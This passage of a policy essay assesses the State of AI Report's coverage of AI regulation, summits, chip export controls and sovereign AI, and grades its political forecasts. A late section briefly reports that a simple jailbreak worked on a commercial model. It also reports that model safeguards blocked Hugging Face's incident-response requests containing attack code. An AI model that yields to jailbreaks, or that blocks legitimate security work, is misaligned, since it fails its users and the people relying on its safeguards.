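| European Union | AI Act close to adoption, with added duties for foundation models | Act passed; first bans due in February 2025 |
| China | Rules on recommendation, synthetic media and generative AI | Officials test models with tens of thousands of questions before release |
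| United States | Federal law unlikely soon; companies make voluntary promises | Executive order in force; states write their own laws |

The grouping is useful but combines very different systems. The EU was writing one law for nearly all uses of AI, while China's regulators had issued separate rules for particular technologies, and those rules included censorship. The 2023 edition also reported that a national Chinese AI law was expected later that year, but none appeared. Canada's bill died when the country's parliament was suspended in January 2025.

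Benaich's team was fairly sceptical about voluntary commitments. In July 2023 leading American companies had promised the White House that they would let third parties evaluate their models. The team pointed out that the promises did not specify who the third parties would be and that a company could in theory ignore their findings.

### The executive order, SB 1047 and the AI Act

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 was addressed mostly to government agencies. Its main requirement for companies was to notify the government and share safety test results when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The order set no standard that a model had to pass, so Benaich and Chalmers went too far in describing it as making the voluntary commitments binding. They also placed the threshold only "slightly" above GPT-4, whereas the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about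 a fifth of that amount. But they correctly identified the order's main weakness, which was that a president could revoke it at will. The Republican platform promised to do so, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

California's legislature tried to go further with SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety, a research group concerned with extinction risk, sponsored the bill. After companies, investors and prominent Democrats objected, the legislature amended it to drop a planned agency for frontier models, but OpenAI and Meta still opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, less than two weeks before the seventh edition came out. He thought it would give the public "a false sense of security" and hold back useful innovation.

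Benaich and Chalmers made the amended bill sound weaker than it was. They wrote that its controversial provisions on reporting, compliance and enforcement were gone, but the version Newsom vetoed still required safety plans, outside audits and incident reports, and the state's attorney general could still sue. They also listed Anthropic as a supporter, but Anthropic had said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs and that it was not certain of this.

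The EU did pass its AI Act. In Air Street Press, Benaich described frantic rewriting as language models took off, followed by chaotic negotiations in December 2023. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the rules for foundation models. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, and it entered into force that August.

The final law sets basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model and stricter duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Benaich and Chalmers wrongly wrote that the stricter duties depended on whether a company deployed its model in a sensitive setting. The actual rule applies to the largest laboratories however their customers use the models.

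They also included a slide on American companies that were withholding products from Europe. Anthropic's Claude had reached European users only in May 2024, and Meta was not offering them its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Some of the examples had little to do with the AI Act. Apple, for instance, blamed the delay of its AI features on the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

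### Bletchley and Seoul

The 2023 edition gave the coming summit a single bullet point. Benaich and his team expected major democracies and China to attend, and they thought Britain wanted to present itself as the world's leading centre for safety research. They also thought that governments were struggling to agree and that the largest laboratories were filling the gap with their own proposals, such as OpenAI's call for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

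The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China, the EU and others signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing to cooperate on identifying risks and to develop policies based on them. Leading AI companies also agreed to "deepen" the British government's access to their models. Benaich and Chalmers reported that Anthropic did so, letting the AI Safety Institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The United States, Japan and Canada set up smaller institutes of their own.

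At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to make their AI rules compatible with one another. Benaich and Chalmers thought the summit process was high-level and non-binding, and noticed that France, the next host, was already turning the discussion from safety to economic benefits. But they left out the most specific result from Seoul, a voluntary promise by 16 companies to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing a model.

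### How the A800 escaped the chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the American chip controls on 7 October 2022, four days before the 2022 edition came out, and that edition left them out. The 2023 edition came out five days before the bureau revised the controls. NVIDIA's products for China show how both rules worked.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. The bureau measured power by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The limit was 4,800. NVIDIA's A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score was 624 × 8 = 4,992. It also exactly reached the limit for exchanging data, 600 gigabytes per second.

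NVIDIA then made the A800, which kept the A100's processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Slower links hinder training when thousands of chips work on one model. On 17 October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-rate test, and the A800 needed a licence too.

| Chip | Processing score | Data rate | Licence under 2022 rule? | Licence under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
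| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

The 2023 rule also covered some weaker chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area, to stop buyers from getting around the limits by linking many small chips. NVIDIA designed the H20 to stay below these limits too. Benaich and Chalmers reported that it was 20% faster than the far more powerful H100 at running language models, and that NVIDIA expected $12 billion in sales. A chip that is poor for training by the government's measure can still be very good at answering users' questions, because that depends more on how fast the chip reads from memory.

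### Did the controls hold back Chinese laboratories?

Benaich and Chalmers thought the controls had done little to stop Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers ranked high on a popular leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and their best models matched the second tier of American ones. Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips in American data centres, as ByteDance did through Oracle. Others bought smuggled chips. One Malaysian broker installed 2,400 H100s in a spare data centre for NVIDIA's inspectors to see, then shipped the chips to China.

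This evidence is weaker than it looks. On another slide, Benaich and Chalmers reported worries that the leaderboard mostly measured which writing style people preferred. Chinese laboratories had also bought more than $1 billion of A800s and similar chips before the 2023 rule, so their 2024 models are a poor test of its effect. A shortage of chips had led them to put unusual effort into making their models efficient, which suggests the controls did constrain them.

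The smuggling figures also support both sides. A Hong Kong broker paid $180 million for 4,800 H100s and sold them for $230 million, about $48,000 each and a mark-up of 28%. Buyers could therefore evade the controls, but they had to pay more. The quantity was also small by American standards, since Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 H100s in a single cluster. The controls had clearly failed to keep Chinese laboratories from building good models, but a leaderboard cannot show whether those laboratories would have been further ahead with unlimited chips.

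China's own chips were a clearer disappointment. In 2023 Huawei surprised observers with a phone containing a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, but Benaich's team advised against reading too much into it because SMIC was still about five years behind TSMC. A year later, four out of five of Huawei's 910B AI chips were reportedly defective. China had meanwhile restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and blocked Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli manufacturer Tower.

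### Did the framing change after Hogarth left?

A count of the politics slides by subject shows that something changed:

| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and global governance | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Chips | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Computing power for researchers | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Defence and war | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Elections, culture and public opinion | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Jobs and the economy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
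| Energy | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| State investment and nationalisation | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 16 | 20 |

Events alone can explain why the chapter gave more space to regulation after Hogarth left. The 2022 edition came out seven weeks before ChatGPT, as the introduction later added to its web page, *State of AI Report 2022*, mentions. In the following year the EU rewrote its AI law, China regulated generative AI and the White House got promises from companies, all of which any author would have covered. Chips kept their three slides, so the added coverage of regulation did not displace the rivalry with China.

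The phrase "AI nationalism" doesn't help to date a change either, since it disappeared while Hogarth was still a co-author, but his ideas continued to appear in the report. The 2024 edition describes how American pressure made the Emirati company G42 sell its Chinese holdings. It also has a slide on whether the United States would nationalise its AI laboratories, the last item on Hogarth's 2018 list, and there Benaich and Chalmers answered that it would not.

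The report's tone on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, changed more. In 2022, Hogarth and Benaich presented the case for concern without quoting a critic. They called safety research "extremely neglected" and praised Britain for "acknowledging" catastrophic risks. In one forecast, they wrote of "the risk we are facing by letting AI capabilities run ahead of safety", as if the risk were settled. In 2023, Benaich's team told readers to take the whole safety chapter "with a grain of salt" and devoted a slide to sceptics, quoting Yann LeCun, Marc Andreessen and others.

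The glossary also changed its definition of AI safety, from a field concerned with "catastrophic risks" in 2022 to one concerned with "risks (minor to catastrophic)" in 2023. The number of safety slides about the debate over catastrophic risk and the people and money behind it hardly grew, from about six of 12 in 2022 to seven of 17 in 2023.

Events explain part of this, because critics became much louder once the debate reached newspapers and parliaments, but they don't explain the new definition very well. Hogarth's absence is a plausible cause, given what he had published in April. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student who had helped produce the 2022 edition, also went into government and helped set up the AI Safety Institute. The report's website names Benaich as the sole author since 2023, but four people signed that year's edition and two signed the next. Alex Chalmers joined for the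 2023 edition from a consultancy where he had advised AI laboratories and other technology companies. His policy background could account for both the cooler tone and the closer attention to legislation.

Hogarth and Benaich were sceptical of regulation before any of these changes, and had called the EU "heavy handed" in 2021. By 2024 the report was mocking the companies, and one slide summed up their change of attitude since 2023 as going from "AI is dangerous" to "Plz use my app".

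The report disclosed its connection to the taskforce only once. The 2023 edition's slide on British regulation notes that "SOAI co-author Ian Hogarth" leads the taskforce, and calls it apparently the first of its kind in the world. The page on conflicts of interest does not mention him. In 2024, Benaich and Chalmers gave the AI Safety Institute its own slide and wrote that other governments were emulating Britain, but did not mention there that Hogarth chaired the institute. The praise was defensible, since other countries did copy the institute, but readers should have known about the connection.

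### The political forecasts

In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments". It later graded this a hit, citing the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The grade is fair, although the word "limited" makes the forecast hard to get wrong. One exception was the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024. Its duties are general, and it was not yet in force when the forecast's year ended.

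The team also predicted that the American or British competition authority would investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and the report counts this as a hit too. Britain's authority asked for comments in December 2023, and the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the companies to hand over information the next month. Neither step was a formal merger investigation, and the British authority concluded in March 2025 that it had no power to open one. The hit is still fair, because the team predicted only that an authority would "investigate".

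A forecast that a generative AI media company would be investigated over misuse related to the 2024 American election was less successful. The official scorecard still lists it as a partial with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time", but the election is long past, so on that evidence the forecast was wrong.

In 2024 Benaich and Chalmers predicted that the EU would apply the AI Act more softly than expected because lawmakers worried that they had overreached. The State of AI Report graded this "partial" because the European Commission was phasing in the duties and relying on a voluntary code for general-purpose models. Both features were already in the Act when the forecast was made, so they are poor evidence of softening. Better evidence came in November 2025, a month after the forecast's year ended, when the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems from August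 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models had already begun to apply in 2025. The forecast was right about the direction but early, and the report kept the grade at "partial" in 2026.

The two also predicted that a foreign state would invest at least $10 billion in a large American AI lab and that this would trigger a national security review. They had good reason to expect something similar, because Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund had become the main buyer of the bankrupt exchange FTX's 8% stake in Anthropic, and the sellers had turned down a Saudi bid on security grounds. The State of AI Report again grades the prediction as partial, but explains that the Gulf states' large projects were partnerships to build infrastructure, "not direct lab investments". By that account, neither the investment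 nor the review happened, so the prediction was wrong.

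## 2025: sovereign AI, chip deals and deregulation, and how the forecasts turned out

Benaich published the eighth edition with new collaborators on 9 October 2025. It was the first since the change of government in the United States. In its politics chapter, the State of AI Report 2024 had concluded that the United States would not nationalise its AI laboratories. A year later the government still had not done so, but it had begun buying stakes in other companies.

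In his launch essay for Air Street Press (2025), Benaich wrote that the US government was "turning capitalist". He cited its golden share in US Steel (a right to veto certain decisions), its stakes in the chipmaker Intel and the rare-earth miner MP Materials, and its cut of NVIDIA's sales in China. Hogarth's 2018 list of things states might do included direct investment in key companies, though his main example was Britain.

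Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the word "capitalist" a clear error, because public ownership of the means of production is socialism. He allowed for one other reading, that the government now behaves like a single capitalist chasing profit. He is right about the word, but "socialist" also goes too far. A minority stake leaves Intel mostly privately owned, and a cut of revenue is more like a licence fee than ownership. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, more accurately describes federal policy as having moved from a market-driven approach towards state influence.

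### Which chips China may buy

The cut of NVIDIA's sales came out of a reversal. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, the chip NVIDIA had designed to stay below the 2023 limits, and sales stopped. By August it had allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. According to a summary of Benaich's presentation on the blog survival8 (2025), export controls continued to "zigzag", and they went on doing so after the edition came out:

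| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 |
| July and August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again, for 15% of the revenue |
| November 2025 | Trump ruled out only NVIDIA's best chips, then reportedly decided to ban the scaled-down ones too |
| December 2025 | Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 |
| January 2026 | Began reviewing licences for such chips case by case, and imposed a 25% tariff |

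The two November positions were four days apart, according to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*. The January terms come from Molodetz's *Geopolitical AI Races and Governance Gaps*, an anonymous web page.

The rules became looser over the whole period, although "zigzag" accurately describes the changes from month to month. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the Commerce Department's measure of processing power, compared with 2,368 for the H20 and a limit of 4,800 in the 2022 rule. Washington therefore agreed to allow sales to China of a chip more than six times as powerful, on that measure, as the H20, which it had blocked in April.

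The fee also makes the purpose of the controls harder to understand, because if a chip is dangerous in Chinese hands, a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make it safer. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, called for stricter enforcement of chip controls the same summer the government allowed H20 sales again.

The plan's stated aim is global dominance in AI. Three executive orders came with it (DGA Group, *AI Summer Update 2025*, 2025). The first is meant to keep "woke AI" out of federal purchasing, the second sets up a programme to export American AI, and the third speeds up permits for data centres. The export programme bundles hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Benaich (2025) pointed out in *State of AI Report 2025* that a country could host a data centre and still depend on foreign suppliers for the other layers.

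### Paris and the safety institutes

The mood had already changed by the third AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Governments had talked mainly about safety at Bletchley, but in Paris it moved to side events, according to DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025). President Macron promoted France as a place to build AI, while Vice President Vance attacked European regulation. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, concluded that many states now put AI sovereignty and market dominance ahead of global rules based on human rights.

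Benaich wrote that the network of AI safety institutes had "collapsed", that Washington had stopped attending its meetings, and that the US and UK had rebranded "safety" as "security". Mowshowitz thought this unfair to the British institute, though he agreed that the White House had dismissed people who worry about existential risk or want international coordination. His objection is reasonable, but Benaich was describing the network, which can fail even if one member keeps working. Benaich was wrong about the American institute's new name, which is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Only the British institute, which grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, put "security" in its name.

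Mowshowitz also disputed the edition's explanation for the laboratories' weaker safety practices. Anthropic had retreated from some commitments, Google DeepMind had published a model's safety documentation three weeks late, and xAI had missed a deadline of its own. He agreed that the record was grim, but thought the Trump administration had played only a minor role and that little would have been different under Kamala Harris. Nobody can test that, but his account is more convincing than Benaich's because the commitments were voluntary under Biden too, and the companies chose not to meet them.

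### Buying sovereignty from one supplier

The 2025 edition, quoted in Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025), covered a surge of sovereign AI projects, from South Korea to Saudi Arabia. France announced €109 billion of private investment, while the Gulf states used their sovereign wealth funds. Some countries wanted models that preserve their language and culture, and others were building national computing clusters or training large numbers of people.

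Benaich's team warned about "sovereignty washing", because a project that doesn't build local skills and companies can leave a country more dependent on foreign supply chains. They also described Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, as an "evangelist" who toured the world persuading governments to buy his chips in the name of independence. In June 2025 Huang told a London audience that Britain had enviable researchers but was the largest AI ecosystem without its own infrastructure. In *Sovereign AI in 2025*, Dale (2025) called Huang's criticism somewhat self-serving, since that infrastructure would consist largely of NVIDIA chips.

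Sovereign AI differs from the AI nationalism Hogarth described in 2018. His nationalist state has or is seeking a domestic champion, and it wants power over its rivals. Most states that buy sovereign AI have no champion and mainly want to be less exposed to foreign ones. They pay an American company for this, which sends much of the money abroad. Their aim is closer to the "AI Patriotism" he recommended to Britain, Canada and South Korea. But he wanted Britain to own a leading laboratory, and a cluster of imported chips is a poor substitute for that.

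Hogarth's original term, AI nationalism, fits the United States much better. In 2025 it invested in its own companies, decided which foreign customers they could serve and promoted their products to allies. By the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, the Trump administration had also adopted the phrase "sovereign AI". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found this ironic because many countries wanted sovereignty to rely less on the United States, and the American offer left the chips, models and cloud services under US control.

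But complete independence is probably the wrong standard. Brookings (2026) argues that no country can separate entirely from the research, supply chains and data that AI depends on, and that governments should manage their dependence instead. By that standard, a national cluster of NVIDIA chips has some value even if it doesn't make a country sovereign.

Europe had little money to manage its dependence. According to the 2025 slides, the United States had 17 times the EU's AI supercomputing capacity and nine times China's. Benaich wrote that Europe was clearly "being left behind", but it was less clearly behind China, which the EU had overtaken in private AI investment. The United States had $109 billion of that investment, the EU $8 billion and China $5 billion.

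China did better with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and use. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 40% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and Chinese models had overtaken Meta's. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes China's focus on open-weight models partly to US export controls, since a country short of chips has good reason to offer cheap models that others run on their own machines. If that's right, the controls helped create the main rival to the American exports that Washington was promoting.

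### June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. News Times' *No longer a fable not a myth either* (2026) reported that officials gave no detailed written reason but presented oral evidence that a fairly simple jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, worked on Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly tell which users were affected, so it switched off both models for everyone. It announced on 1 July that it was restoring access.

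Export controls on machine learning itself were only a proposal in the 2019 edition. Seven years later, the government applied them to two commercial products.

*State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) took the episode as proof that Washington could withdraw critical technology "with immediate effect". This supports the warning about sovereignty washing but also shows that it was too narrow, because the worry in 2025 was mostly about supply chains. A government that has bought NVIDIA chips still has them if US policy changes, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to the models at once, wherever their data centres were.

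Open-weight models don't have this weakness, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. Benaich gives the example of Hugging Face, which was investigating an intrusion that same year when the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for containing attack code. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

The directive also makes it harder to describe American policy as deregulation, because an administration that objected to rules for AI companies had kept the power to stop a particular product. The directive came only weeks after an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing, and Washington did not consult its allies, according to a commentary by Social Cyber. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) argued that the government was still running what amounted to a licensing regime after it lifted the controls.

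Governments kept funding sovereign AI. Benaich counted about $138 billion in pledges from selected programmes, some still in procurement and others already delivering computing capacity. NVIDIA reported more than $30 billion in sovereign AI revenue for its 2026 financial year. By comparison, four American technology companies planned about $733 billion of capital spending in 2026. The EU made a first contribution of €1 billion to its planned "gigafactories", large clusters of AI chips. The full plan seeks up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money. Benaich notes that these figures measure different things, and the pledges may not all be spent.

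Benaich thinks Europe should aim to have enough domestic capability to keep essential work going through a cutoff, and something to bargain with, such as land with a power supply for data centres. The June directive makes this a sensible goal. But he also invests in European AI companies, including Wayve and Black Forest Labs, which could gain from more European spending. Dubach (2025), in *The State of AI Report 2025*, had already called the previous edition obviously biased because its author runs an AI investment fund.

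### The political forecasts of 2025

Four of the ten forecasts in the 2025 edition were about politics. Critics disagreed about how bold the ten were. Mowshowitz called them aggressive and reported a language model's estimate that about three would come true. DeepLearning.AI's review, *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), treated most of them as unsurprising. Two came true, five partly came true and three did not, which suggests that Mowshowitz was closer.

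Benaich predicted that "AI neutrality" would emerge as a foreign policy doctrine among countries that could not or did not develop sovereign AI. He graded this a miss because neutral AI hubs attracted discussion but no state adopted such a doctrine. The grade is fair. The forecast assumed that some governments would publicly give up on sovereign AI, but many were still pledging to develop it.

The State of AI Report forecast that Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, so an order was the obvious alternative. States were passing record numbers of AI bills, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

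On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The order did not ban anything, and it made exceptions for child safety, data-centre permits and government procurement. The State of AI Report team graded its forecast as partial. Before the grading, the team's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* had said that a lower-court ruling against the order would argue for a partial, and that if the lawsuits never reached the Supreme Court in time, "the miss is ours". The scorecard cites no court ruling, so the forecast was a miss by the team's own test.

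Benaich predicted that local opposition to data centres would spread across the US and sway certain elections in 2026. The first part came true. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 45 projects, worth nearly $68 billion, in the second quarter. Critics of data centres won primaries, and the subject came up in Georgia's debates for governor and attorney general.

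Benaich graded the forecast a partial in October, before the November elections, which was right at the time. A win by an opponent of data centres would not be enough to make it a hit, because the issue must have changed a result. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) nevertheless puts it at the top of the list.

The only political forecast scored as correct was that a major AI lab would go back to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the Trump administration. Mowshowitz had given this about a 15% chance because he counted at most five labs as major, and one of them, Meta, was already open. As evidence, the scorecard cites releases by Poolside and NVIDIA, a commitment by the start-up Reflection, and support from major labs for open-weight advocacy.

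This grade is generous, and a partial would have been more accurate. The State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* describes a strong hit as a major frontier lab releasing, or promising, a model at or near the frontier and explicitly citing American competitiveness or policy as the reason. Benaich wrote in 2026 that the frontier was a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the scorecard records no release by any of them. Advocacy also requires less of a lab than giving away a model.

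### The whole record

The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit. For the 2025 forecasts, the hit rate was only 20%, but it rises to 45% with partials counted as half, because half of those forecasts were partials.

The report last published scores by topic in July 2026, before it graded the 2025 forecasts. Geopolitics then had 38% and policy 67%. Three of the new forecasts belong to geopolitics (open models, neutrality and data centres) and one, on Trump's order, belongs to policy:

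| Topic | July 2026 | Score | With 2025 added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 1 hit, 1 partial, 2 misses | 1.5 of 4, or 38% | 2 hits, 2 partials, 3 misses | 3 of 7, or 43% |
| Policy | 3 hits, 2 partials, 1 miss | 4 of 6, or 67% | 3 hits, 3 partials, 1 miss | 4.5 of 7, or 64% |

With seven forecasts in each group, changing a single grade can move a score by up to 14 points. If the open-models forecast were graded a partial, geopolitics would fall to 36%, and if the forecast about Trump were graded a miss, policy would fall to 57%. Chance could also explain the low score for geopolitics, because a forecaster who is right 57% of the time, the report's overall rate, would get three or fewer out of seven about 35% of the time. The figures therefore can't show that Benaich and his co-authors are worse at forecasting geopolitics than other subjects.

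The score also depends on which forecasts count as geopolitics. The State of AI Report files both the 2018 forecast about Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers and the forecast that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of Arm under hardware, although both were about relations between states. Moving them to geopolitics barely changes the score, to 44%, because the chipmaker forecast is a miss and the Arm forecast is a hit. If the chipmaker forecast were also graded "Yes", as Hogarth and Benaich graded it in 2022, the score would be 56%.

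The State of AI Report grades its own forecasts and tells readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". It gives a reason for every verdict, which is better than most forecasters do and lets readers dispute the grades. Mowshowitz thought the grades for the 2024 forecasts were tough but fair. He recorded the forecasts on Gulf investment and the AI Act as "no", whereas the scorecard now has both as partials, but he may have counted anything short of a hit as a "no".

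The State of AI Report also says that it never edits a forecast's wording after publication, but its scorecard contains an exception. In 2023 the team predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running models, and the 2024 edition broadened this to "acquires or builds". The scorecard counts the forecast as a hit because Sam Altman was reportedly raising huge sums and large cloud companies were designing their own chips. This explanation mentions no acquisition, so the hit depends on the new wording.

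The State of AI Report defends its 57% record on the grounds that most of its forecasts concern unlikely events, and that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". Many of the forecasts do concern unlikely events, but several of the correct ones predicted little change: self-driving cars would remain in research and development, global AI governance would make limited progress, and NVIDIA's challengers would not significantly weaken its position.
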